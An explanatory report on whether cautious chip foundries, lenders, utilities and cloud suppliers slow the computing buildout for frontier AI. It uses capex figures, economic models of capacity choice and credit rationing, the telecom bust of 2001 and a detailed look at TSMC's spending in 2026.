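# Do cautious suppliers and lenders slow the buildout of computing for frontier AI?

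## What does a frontier AI buildout need, and who has to agree to it?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training takes a very large number of specialised chips working together in data centres, the largest of which now draw as much electricity as a big city. No frontier developer makes all of this for itself. Chip factories, power companies, landlords, banks and cloud companies put money into a site long before anyone knows what it will earn, and any of them can decline. A market brake is a slowdown in the buildout caused by suppliers, lenders or buyers holding back out of commercial caution, rather than by law or agreement.

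The caution comes partly from the size of the sums. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chip factories, servers and data centres. The heaviest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, which build data centres for themselves and for others. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had given by the end of October and arrives at $720–740 billion of capex for 2026. In January the same total was about $640 billion. The market research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, expects $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

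The size of a single site is usually measured in gigawatts. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of that pays for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including the building, the cooling and the land. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a newer figure from Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, of up to $47 billion for sites with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Sites of about that size now exist. For November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas,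 at 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

### Who wants the computing, and who signs for it

Abilene is a good site to follow from plan to use, because reporters and the deal's own lawyers have described most of its contracts. OpenAI had relied on Microsoft alone and was unhappy with the capacity on offer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secures $11.6 billion for mega data center*. Oracle, a software and cloud company, took a 15-year lease on the Abilene campus and sub-leases it to OpenAI, an arrangement that the technology writer M.G. Siegler has analysed. The owners are Crusoe, a data centre developer that also operates the site, and funds of the investment firm Blue Owl. If OpenAI stopped paying because its revenue disappointed, Oracle would still owe the rent.

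Anthropic offers the clearest view of how much a developer itself can put at risk, because it had to publish its obligations when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. Its compute commitments total $900.9 billion and stretch to 2045, according to the amended filing of November 10 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, while Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Other published totals differ, partly because the filing's measures overlap. Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

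Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that too little computing capacity sends customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company without the revenue to pay for it. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its expectations. So even the company that most wants the computing is somewhat cautious.

Google and Meta build much of their own computing, while Anthropic has mostly bought it from cloud companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, broke down the largest of Anthropic's commitments, which are at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and about $45 billion to Microsoft. These are take-or-pay terms, so Anthropic must pay for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it, but only as the clouds deliver it. Anthropic therefore carries the risk that demand for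 its models falls short, while the cloud companies carry the risks that a site opens late and that Anthropic cannot pay.

The seller may also be a neocloud, a younger and often heavily indebted company that rents out AI chips. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, reported that near-term capacity at CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, was "effectively sold out" in August 2026 and that its backlog of orders had reached $104 billion. A neocloud owes much of its rental income to lenders and has little other income if its chips sit idle, while a hyperscaler would still have income from advertising, shopping or software.

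### Who lends

Bank debt paid for most of Abilene's construction. JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion loan for the first two buildings and then led a $7.1 billion loan for six more, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about $5 billion in cash. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, reports that a large cloud company had leased the whole first phase on long terms months before it opened. A bank lends against that lease more than against the buildings themselves. The owners' cash also takes the first loss, so on these figures the campus could lose about a third of its value before the bank lost any principal. Construction loans usually last only a few years, until a finished and occupied building can support longer debt, so the bank's exposure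 is much shorter than Oracle's.

Those loans cover the smaller part of the cost. If Epoch AI's split between hardware and everything else holds at Abilene, a campus with $15 billion of building costs needs about $32 billion of computing hardware, which also has to be financed. Neoclouds often use the hardware itself as collateral. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave closed a $3.1 billion loan secured by its computing infrastructure and also raised more than $10 billion in unsecured and convertible debt, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*.

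Chips are awkward collateral because nobody is sure how long they will remain worth running, and a lender that expects seven years of use will have lent far too much if they last only three. Epoch AI modeled a one-gigawatt site owned by a hyperscaler and estimated its yearly cost at about $8.5 billion. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

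Suppliers have also started to lend. Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPU chips, has agreed to buy up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic. The notes pay Anthropic's chip rent, and their 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If demand for Anthropic's models is weaker than expected, Broadcom would lose future orders and might not be repaid. Meta, by contrast, has moved risk off its own accounts. It is paying for 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029.

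### Land and power

A site also needs electricity, which requires the consent of a utility, the company that runs the local grid or delivers power over it. The utility has to study the request and often has to build a substation or new lines. Some developers build gas-fired generation on the site instead. Either way, the equipment lasts for decades and can't be moved if the customer leaves.

Power contracts are therefore the longest in the chain. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), an analysis for data centre investors, reports that some of Anthropic's dedicated power and data centre arrangements have initial terms of 20 years. Anthropic must pay for the computing whether it uses it or not, and it bears the fuel cost without a cap. Its leases on chips from Broadcom run for five years. A power contract like this will outlast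 several generations of the hardware it powers, and the plant's owner depends on one tenant's ability to pay into the 2040s, whereas a lender on chips can repossess them.

The public also has a stake, because a utility's other customers may end up paying if a data centre raises the cost of the grid. Anthropic has publicly committed to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its sites cause, including the cost of the grid works.

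### Chips, memory and packaging

The hardware order can come later than the lease. Anthropic says its strategy is to secure buildings early and put off the larger spending on chips, though it still procures computing 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Nvidia and Google design most of the relevant chips but leave all the manufacturing to foundries, companies that make chips designed by others. TSMC of Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips. The processors also need stacks of fast memory, which a handful of companies produce, and a packaging step that joins memory and processor. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging delays the server.

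The foundry has perhaps the least protection of all the parties. *TSMC Risk*, an essay in the technology newsletter Stratechery, explains that nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital expenditures, which don't shrink when orders fall. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so TSMC has to bet on demand several years ahead. If it guesses too high, it has idle factories and weaker prices for years. If it guesses too low, much of the loss falls on the hyperscalers, which lose revenue because they don't have enough chips.

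The Information has reported delays in installing the water cooling that Nvidia's fast chips require, and in getting the chips to run once they arrive. Builders broke ground at Abilene in June 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the site had the computing power of about 130,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips by September 2025, and about 510,000 by May 2026. A full campus does not necessarily mean a bigger training run, because operators can split a site among many jobs, and a developer decides how much of its capacity goes to training the next model and how much to serving customers.

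### What counts as a market brake

Many delays in this chain have nothing to do with cautious suppliers or lenders. Lead time, the time between deciding to build something and being able to use it, would exist even if everyone were willing to take risks. When Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast by $5 billion in October 2026, it blamed late deliveries of capacity from third parties. Permits, environmental reviews, export controls or a statutory cap on training would also bind a company, however willing its lenders were. A developer's decision to delay a model on safety grounds doesn't count as a market brake either.

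One way to sort the cases is to ask which delays would remain if every party agreed tomorrow to commit its money. Those delays come from lead times or law, and the rest come from caution. This test is rough, partly because companies willing to take risks can shorten lead times. xAI built the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, while Epoch AI considers one to two years typical. Past caution can also cause today's lead times. Stratechery blames the chip shortage on TSMC's flat investment earlier in the decade, but the test would count a buyer's wait for chips today as lead time.

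A refusal does not always slow the buildout. By Siegler's account, Elon Musk's xAI walked away from the Abilene site and Microsoft passed on it before Oracle took the lease. The campus was built anyway, and Epoch AI's records now list Microsoft as owner and user of an expansion there. Caution therefore slows the buildout only if many parties hold back at once or the one that does is hard to replace. Tenants and banks can usually be replaced, but TSMC has few substitutes, and a site can seldom choose among utilities.

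It also matters which limit is the binding constraint, the only one whose loosening would immediately speed the buildout. A bank that refuses a loan for a data centre with no chips coming delays very little. Informed observers disagree about which limit is binding. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January 2026 that cloud customers had named silicon as their bottleneck and told TSMC not to worry about power. Ten months later, Global Data Center Hub concluded from Anthropic's filing that power was the binding constraint.

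Finding out whether cautious suppliers and lenders slow the buildout therefore means examining the evidence for each party. Even if they do, slower building may not make AI safer. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that developers could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two after growth in their total computing slowed, by devoting a larger share of that computing to training. Developers can also find methods that need less computing for the same result. And if progress did slow, the extra months would help only if somebody used them to make the models safer.

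## Why would a supplier or lender turn down business that looks profitable?

A foundry that turns away orders today usually decided how much to build years ago, before anyone knew how many orders would come. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting of AI investment and production, describes future demand as the key variable for AI companies and as extremely uncertain. Building too much can lead to losses and financial stress, while building too little leaves customers with poor or unreliable service. Economists have a simple tool for weighing these two risks, the newsvendor model, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers in the morning, misses sales if they run out, and is stuck with any left in the evening.

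### How much capacity is worth building

Suppose a company pays c for each unit of capacity, whether or not anybody uses it, and earns p for each unit that is used. Adding a unit is worthwhile as long as p multiplied by the chance that the unit will be used is more than c, so the company should stop when that chance falls to c/p. The chance that demand fits within capacity is then (p − c)/p, which is also the profit margin on each unit sold. A company with an 80% margin should therefore build enough to meet demand in 80% of possible futures, while one with a 20% margin should build only enough for the 20% with the lowest demand.

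Suppose a foundry's capacity costs $1,000 a unit and sells for $3,000, a margin of two-thirds, and demand is equally likely to land anywhere from 100 to 300 units. The foundry earns the most on average by building about 233 units, two-thirds of the way up the range. That is more than the average demand of 200, but a third of the time the foundry will still run short and turn away customers willing to pay three times what the capacity cost. A shortage is therefore weak evidence that a supplier built too little to maximize its expected profit.

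The customers would prefer more than 233 units. If a chip is worth $10,000 to them, ten times its cost, and they paid for the factory themselves, they would build 280, because even a unit with a one in ten chance of being useful would pay for itself. Going from 233 units to 280 would reduce the foundry's average profit by about $16,000 and bring its customers about $71,000.

Because of that gap, both sides can gain from a deal. If customers agree to cover half the cost of any idle capacity, each excess unit costs the foundry $500 instead of $1,000, and its best choice rises to about 260 units. On average, the foundry then gains about $27,000, and the customers gain about $18,000 after paying for the idle units. Prepayments and take-or-pay contracts have a similar effect. Such deals are harder to reach when a supplier has many customers, because each would prefer that the others pay for capacity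 they can all use.

The model covers only one selling season, but a chip factory lasts for many years, and capacity that stands idle this year may fill up next year. When demand is growing steadily, building too much often means building too early, which costs a year or two of interest and depreciation rather than the whole price of the factory. The example therefore probably overstates how careful a foundry should be. On the other hand, the model holds the price fixed, whereas in a real glut the price falls on every chip the foundry sells. It also assumes that demand is real, but customers who fear a shortage may order more than they need, and those extra orders disappear once supply catches up.

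### Risk aversion, pessimism or market power

Economists call a company risk-averse if it would accept a lower average profit to reduce the chance of a bad outcome. The foundry in the example is not risk-averse, since it picks the capacity with the highest average profit. Many real companies probably are, and they would build fewer than 233 units. C.C. Wei has said that careless spending on new factories would be "a big disaster" for TSMC, as Stratechery reported. That remark is consistent with risk aversion, but also with caring only about average profit.

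Pessimism about demand would have much the same effect. With the same margin and rule, a foundry that expected demand of between 100 and 250 units would build 200. Foundries also have some reason to discount what customers tell them, because a customer who pays nothing for idle capacity loses nothing by exaggerating. Wei said he had spent three or four months talking to TSMC's customers, and their customers, to make sure the demand was real.

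A third possibility is market power. A dominant supplier may keep capacity low because scarcity holds prices up. Or it may have little to lose by turning customers away, which is closer to Stratechery's explanation of TSMC's behaviour. Nvidia, Apple and others have few good alternatives, so when TSMC can't fill an order it loses that sale but rarely the customer. If there were a credible rival, more of those customers could leave. If each order that the foundry in the example turned away also cost it $2,000 of later business, it would build 260 units without any help from its customers.

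All of these look the same from the outside, because in each case the supplier builds less than its customers ask for, but they differ in how long the caution should last. Pessimism should fade as forecasts turn into paid orders. Customers can overcome a newsvendor's caution by sharing the cost of idle capacity, and they could do the same for a supplier that simply dislikes risk, though they would have to pay more. Market power lasts until a competitor is ready, and Stratechery points out that getting a chip to work on a different foundry's process takes years.

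### The value of waiting

Unlike the newspaper seller, who has to decide in the morning, a company thinking about a factory can often wait and learn more first, which is valuable when the investment can't be undone. Imagine a factory that costs $100 million and will turn out to be worth either $180 million or $60 million, with equal chances. The company will know which in a year. If it builds now, it makes $20 million on average. If it waits, it builds only in the good case, so it has a 50% chance of making $80 million, which is worth about $36 million today at a 10% discount rate. The company is therefore right to turn down the investment now, even though the expected profit is positive.

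McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a company should wait to invest in an irreversible project until its benefits are twice its cost. They assumed that the project's investors had spread their money widely, so the result doesn't depend on a fear of losing everything on one factory.

Pindyck (1986), in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, asked how large a factory a company should build. In his numerical example, a company certain that demand would stay at its current level would install 1.5 units of capacity. If demand instead varies by about 20% a year, which Pindyck considered a conservative figure for many industries, the company should install only 0.67 units. Uncertainty makes an extra unit of capacity more valuable, because its owner can leave it idle in bad years and profit from it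 in good ones, but it raises the value of waiting by even more. The company then adds capacity in spurts, when demand climbs past its earlier peak.

Pindyck assumed that a company can install new capacity as soon as it decides to, but a foundry can't. If a foundry waits a year for better information, its factory opens a year later, and the foundry may miss the demand it was waiting to see. The rule that benefits should be double the cost is therefore probably too strict for chip factories. Waiting is also worth less to a supplier with close competitors, because they can take the opportunity first. If a year's delay let a rival capture half the gain in the example above, waiting would be worth only $18 million, and the company should build at once.

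The argument applies more directly to buyers of servers. Anthropic secures buildings early and puts off spending on chips, which keeps the larger decision open for longer.

### Why lenders are stricter than owners

The owner of a successful data centre keeps whatever is left after repaying the loan, while the lender gets back at most the loan and the interest. This makes lenders more cautious than owners about the same project. Suppose a site costs $100 million, with $20 million from the owner and $80 million from a bank. It has a 75% chance of being worth $200 million and a 25% chance of being worth $20 million. On average it is worth $155 million, which makes it an excellent project for the owner. At 10% interest, however, the bank would receive $88 million in the good case and $20 million in the bad one. That averages $71 million, less than it lent. The bank would have to charge 25% interest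 to break even.

A credit spread is the extra yearly interest a borrower pays above a government bond of the same length. The recovery rate is the share of the loan a lender gets back after a default. Each year the lender earns the spread but risks losing the part it can't recover, so it roughly breaks even when the yearly chance of default is spread/(1 − recovery rate). With a spread of three percentage points, it can tolerate a default risk of 7.5% a year if the recovery rate is 60%, but less than 4% if the recovery rate is 20%.

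When a loan is secured on AI chips, the default risk and the recovery rate are likely to get worse together. A fall in demand for AI computing is the event most likely to bankrupt a neocloud, and it would also cut the resale value of the neocloud's chips. A lender that estimates the two separately, using prices from a good year, will think its loan is much safer than it is.

Although the owner in the example could afford 25%, charging that rate could lower the bank's profit. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) argued in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* that a higher rate can do this by changing who applies for loans and what they do with the money.

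A simplified example shows the first effect. Three out of four applicants for a $100 loan have a safe project that will return $120. The fourth has a risky project with a 60% chance of returning $150 and a 40% chance of returning nothing. The bank can't tell them apart. At 20% interest everyone applies, since the safe borrowers just break even, and the bank collects $108 per loan on average. At any higher rate the safe borrowers drop out. Only the risky borrowers remain, and the bank collects at most $90 per loan on average. The bank therefore has reason to refuse an applicant who offers to pay 30%.

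If more people want loans at 20% interest than the bank has money for, it turns some of them away, even though they look just like the ones it accepts. Economists call this credit rationing. High interest also tempts borrowers who already have a loan to choose a riskier project with a bigger payoff, because it eats up the modest profit of a safe one. Stiglitz and Weiss assumed that banks care only about their average return, so their banks refuse loans without being risk-averse.

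They did not claim that all lending works like this, and it probably describes some AI borrowers better than others. Rationing requires a borrower who knows much more than the lender. Bond investors can study a hyperscaler's accounts, including decades of profits. A neocloud's lenders have to guess how long its chips will stay useful and whether its main tenant will renew, and the neocloud probably has a better idea of both.

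Later work showed that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if companies can sell shares instead of borrowing, an objection Stiglitz acknowledged in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (1995). Models with different assumptions predict that share markets may ration money too. In AI, a frontier developer whose shareholders are still enthusiastic can often get around a bank's refusal by selling shares, while a neocloud that has already borrowed heavily may not be able to.

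Lenders also turn down sound borrowers when they already hold too much similar debt. Banks and bond funds set concentration limits, which cap the share of their money that can go to one borrower or sector. A $10 billion fund with a 5% limit on a sector stops buying once it holds $500 million of that sector's bonds. The break-even formula covers one loan at a time, but twenty loans to data centres that all depend on demand for AI would probably go bad together, and a lender could fail even if it had priced each one correctly.

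A concentration limit reflects risk aversion in the strict sense, since the lender gives up loans that would be profitable on average in order to avoid one very bad year. The lender need not doubt any particular borrower. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) quoted portfolio managers who were not worried that hyperscalers would default but were rethinking their concentration limits because there was so much of the debt. These limits affect a boom more as it goes on, because a fund's room for a sector's bonds grows only as fast as the fund does, while the sector may be borrowing much faster.

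### The telecom bust

Lenders and suppliers can learn from the telecommunications overbuild of the late 1990s. In 1996, Congress opened local telephone markets in the United States to competition, just as the internet was taking off. Investment in the industry boomed from 1997 and collapsed after 2000. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom to the new technology and rules, which made forecasts for the industry very uncertain and ultimately very wrong.

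Much of the money for the telecom boom came from high-yield bonds, which pay more because the borrowers have credit ratings below investment grade and are more likely to default. At the US Federal Communications Commission's *En Banc Hearing* (2002), Rob Gensler, who ran a telecom fund at the investment firm T. Rowe Price, said that more than 30% of the new money in high-yield funds was going to telecom at the peak. He also said that American telecom companies had traditionally reinvested about 20% of their revenue, but reinvested nearly twice that share at the height of the boom. Concentration limits evidently did little to hold the industry back. So lenders' caution varies over time, and in this case it was weakest when companies were building fastest.

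Gensler told the regulator that the telecom industry's capital spending had fallen 15% in 2001 and 30% in 2002, or about 40% over the two years, and that he expected another fall in 2003. Investors like him now wanted companies to pay down debt and return cash instead of growing, and he said he would be happy if they reinvested nothing. The average telecom fund had lost 35%, then 40%, then more than 50% in successive years, which left its investors with less than a fifth of their money.

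The damage went far beyond the funds. In *Remarks of Michael K. Powell* (2002), a speech to investors that same month, the FCC's chairman counted more than 60 bankruptcies, nearly 500,000 lost jobs and a reported $2 trillion of vanished market value. By some estimates the industry still owed nearly $1 trillion. Powell compared the investors to teenagers swimming in somebody else's pool at night, who all run when one of them shouts that the police have come.

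Gensler said that telecom use was still growing nicely, but that companies had no power over prices, so revenue barely grew. A lender to an AI data centre faces the same danger. Even if the use of AI models keeps rising quickly, a glut of computing could push rental prices below what borrowers need to repay their loans. Moody's, a credit rating agency, told the same hearing that "massive overinvestment" in telecom had produced a glut of capacity and too much debt. Overbuilding was not the only cause of the telecom bust, since Powell also blamed fraud and poor regulation, and Gensler also blamed the weak economy.

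Barry Nalebuff, an economist at Yale, was less pessimistic at the hearing. He said the networks were "not going anywhere" and would be there when demand arrived. That would help future internet users but not the lenders who had paid for the cables. An AI overbuild would leave less of lasting value, because most of the money goes to hardware that may be obsolete within a few years.

Chip suppliers had their own slump at the same time. The share of TSMC's factory capacity in use fell from 107% in the third quarter of 2000 to 41% a year later, according to a chart it showed investors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 46.0% to 34.1% in a single quarter, and TSMC (2001) named low utilisation as the main reason. Its sales fell 24.3% in 2001, according to its *Monthly Sales Report* (2002).

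TSMC's 1998 slump was less severe. Utilisation fell to 58% but was back above 100% three quarters later, roughly what one would expect if the company had only built a little too early.

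## Has TSMC's caution limited the supply of AI chips?

In 2026 TSMC has more orders than it can fill, after having too few in 2001, and some observers blame the company's own caution for the shortage. The best-known version of this argument comes from Ben Thompson of Stratechery, who in January 2026 called TSMC a brake on the AI buildout.

Thompson noted that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all told investors a few months earlier that they couldn't meet customers' demand for AI computing. A chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build, so the chips missing in 2026 would have had to come from fabs that TSMC began in about 2023. The hyperscalers started to spend far more soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but TSMC's capex fell in both 2023 and 2024. Thompson concluded that TSMC "didn't buy the AI hype" when its customers did, and that this made the shortage unavoidable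 years in advance. He also expected TSMC to keep limiting supply, because money spent in 2026 produces few chips before 2028 and TSMC was still planning to raise its capex more slowly than the hyperscalers.

TSMC's spending fits his dates. The company spent about $66 billion over 2021 and 2022, an average of $33 billion a year. It then spent about $30 billion in 2023, $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. Wendell Huang, its chief financial officer, gave most of these figures in January, in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

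TSMC's low spending in 2023 roughly followed a plan made before ChatGPT's release. In 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, the company announced that it would spend $100 billion over three years, and it spent about $96 billion from 2021 to 2023. If TSMC made a mistake, it was keeping to that plan when AI demand appeared, and then cutting spending slightly further in 2024.

### Why TSMC held back

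TSMC is cautious partly because it wants to keep its fabs full. Huang said in January that the company was sticking to its "disciplines" to keep utilisation healthy through the whole cycle. Asked about rapid rises in wafer prices, he said they had only just covered rising costs, and the first other reason he gave for TSMC's high profitability was high utilisation. As the newsvendor model predicts, a company that limits capacity to avoid idle machines in a slump will run short in a boom.

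TSMC's budget also follows its sales closely. Capex was about 33% of revenue in both 2024 and 2025, and will be about 35% in 2026 if the company meets its forecasts. In April, Huang told analysts not to expect a sudden surge in this share, and said that if TSMC did its job right, revenue would keep growing faster than capex (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). This is a sensible way to protect profits, but a budget set as a share of this year's sales pays for fabs that open two or three years later, so in a market growing by 40% a year, those fabs will probably be too small.

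When an analyst asked in January whether AI was a bubble, C.C. Wei said he was "also very nervous about it", because TSMC was about to invest $52–56 billion. He had gone to the cloud companies for reassurance. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found them "very rich". They also told him that they had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. "If I knew that, I would anyway", Wei said, without finishing the sentence. It sounds as if the cloud companies planned their electricity years ahead but did not give TSMC a similar plan for chips.

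Even when customers share their plans, TSMC expects less demand than those plans imply. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he believed that every customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", since chief executives are paid to be aggressive. If two AI developers each expect to win 60% of the same market, their combined orders will be a fifth too high, although neither is lying. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate, and checks the buildings, the racks and the progress of the data centres so that its chips won't end up in storage.

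### A budget that kept rising until October

TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales three times during the year, and its capex budget moved too, though less often.

| Earnings call | Forecast growth in 2026 sales (US dollars) | Capex budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | close to 30% | $52–56 billion |
| April | above 30% | towards the high end of $52–56 billion |
| July | slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion |
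| October | about 44% | $60–64 billion |

Wei attributed the increase in July mainly to growing demand and customers pressing for more capacity. He also cited inflation, since TSMC now pays more for its tools and some of the extra billions therefore do not add to chip output. A line for TSMC's newest process, which it calls 2-nanometre, also costs substantially more than a 3-nanometre line with the same output.

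Even so, the new budget weakens one part of Thompson's argument. He used a planned increase of 32% over 2025, but the midpoint of the new range is 52% above 2025. TSMC has also kept up with its customers' revisions, since the midpoint of its range rose by about 15% between January and October, while Fitzgerald's total of the 2026 forecasts from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose by about 14%.

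In October the sales forecast and the capital budget in the table stopped moving together. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports the change. The unchanged budget is weak evidence of caution, because the extra sales of 2026 came from fabs that already existed and only eleven weeks of the year remained in which to spend a bigger budget. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September. To reach even the bottom of its budget range, $60 billion, it would need to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, and it had not spent more than $15.7 billion in any earlier quarter of the year.

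Wei and Huang's prepared remarks on the October call are more informative. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) provides a Chinese transcript. Wei said TSMC had not only talked to customers but also sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at data centres in the United States. The reports were good so far, and he thought the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC was still being prudent in its plans for 2027, but he attributed this to the market for consumer devices, where rising component prices and a shaky economy were hurting sales.

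Investors were much more nervous than Wei that day. Asian chip shares fell sharply on fears about interest rates, the funding of AI projects and calls to slow AI development. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC responded that it saw no sign of slowing demand. The company said demand still exceeded supply after it had allowed for its customers' finances, building progress and electricity. It expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

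In January, Wei hoped that the gap between demand and supply would narrow in 2028 and 2029. By October he could no longer tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC kept building, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. TSMC has not published a figure for the gap. An analyst suggested in July that demand for the most advanced chips was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could make, and Wei would say only that the gap was very big.

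### How much is TSMC building now?

Nearly 20 fabs are under construction around the world, which Wei called unprecedented. Over the next few years TSMC plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan, and another five or six abroad. It also expects to more than double its yearly capacity for 2-nanometre chips in 2027. For comparison, 박 reported that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, although that includes older chips that AI companies don't need.

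TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a process generation, or node, once it had reached its target. In April Wei announced that the company had dropped this rule too for 3-nanometre chips, because of strong AI demand. A new fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, will start making them in the first half of 2027. TSMC's second Arizona fab will follow in the third quarter of 2027, and its second fab in Japan in 2028. In October the company added another Tainan fab to the plan, due in the first half of 2028.

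Wei said in October, roughly, that TSMC has no intention of leaving business to others. That claim is plausible for 2028 and later. It can't be literally true for 2026 and 2027, because a company that is short of capacity leaves business to others whether it intends to or not. The 20 fabs now under construction will do little to ease the shortage in those years, and some of them will package chips made in other fabs.

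TSMC has also kept its freedom to slow down. In July it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion, but when analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said it would depend on the market. In January, April and July, analysts also asked for a three-year spending figure like the one from 2021. Each time, Huang said only that spending over the next three years would be significantly higher than the $101 billion TSMC spent over the last three. Without a public figure that would be embarrassing to abandon, TSMC can quietly postpone a fab if orders weaken.

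Outsiders have had to estimate TSMC's capital spending for 2027. 张 gives forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, while the average in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion. These figures imply growth of 21% to 45% from the midpoint of the 2026 budget. At the low end, TSMC's investment would grow more slowly than its sales have been growing, as Huang said in April that it should, and at the high end it would keep up with sales.

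### Memory, packaging and lithography

More wafers from TSMC would not help if there were too little memory or packaging for AI chips. Memory makers have cut investment sharply before. After prices collapsed in 2022, SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory in AI servers, announced that it would cut its investment for the following year by more than half. Memory is now scarce, and in July Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. High memory prices have also reduced demand for cheaper phones and PCs.

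TSMC does much of the packaging itself, and its shortage is worse there than in chipmaking. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. It is hard to blame this on a refusal to spend, at least recently. Packaging used to take less than 10% of TSMC's capital spending, whereas packaging, testing and mask-making (masks are the stencils for printing chips) now take 10% to 20% of a much larger budget. Packaging revenue grew from about 8% of sales in 2024 to slightly over 10% in 2025. Products have also become more complicated, and some now need so much testing that testing machines have run short.

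TSMC is also more willing to share packaging work. It passes some to specialist packaging companies, and Wei welcomed Intel's competing technology, EMIB-T, because every chip that Intel packages frees TSMC to sell another wafer. For the longer term, TSMC is developing a packaging method meant to cost less. In July, the pilot line for that method needed about another year to mature.

Lithography machines print the circuits on a chip, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet kind that the most advanced chips require. On TSMC's July call, an analyst noted that ASML had just announced a capacity expansion for 2028 and wondered whether rivals might take the extra machines. Huang said on the same call that he foresaw no bottleneck in TSMC's expansion because the company plans with its toolmakers well in advance. By October he was calling equipment supply tight.

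Toolmakers face the same problem as foundries, one step further back in the supply chain, and they have little reason to expand when foundries plan conservatively. TSMC's low spending in 2023 and 2024 may therefore have contributed to the tight supply in late 2026, though neither company has said so.

### What could loosen the limit

TSMC can increase output from its existing fabs. It is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and it shifts work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. It also plans to close two old fabs in Taiwan and use the space for advanced production. Wei said in January that the company would rely mainly on raising productivity in 2026 and 2027, because new fabs couldn't help in time.

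These measures have probably helped a good deal. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion, and the share of wafer revenue from 3-nanometre chips rose from 28% to 33%. Revenue from these chips therefore grew by about 60% in nine months, before any of the new 3-nanometre fabs had opened. Some of this growth came from higher prices, since one analyst estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had been rising by about 20% a year. Over the same period, revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, grew by about 70%, while smartphones fell from 32% of sales to 21%. Weak demand for phones may have freed some capacity for AI chips.

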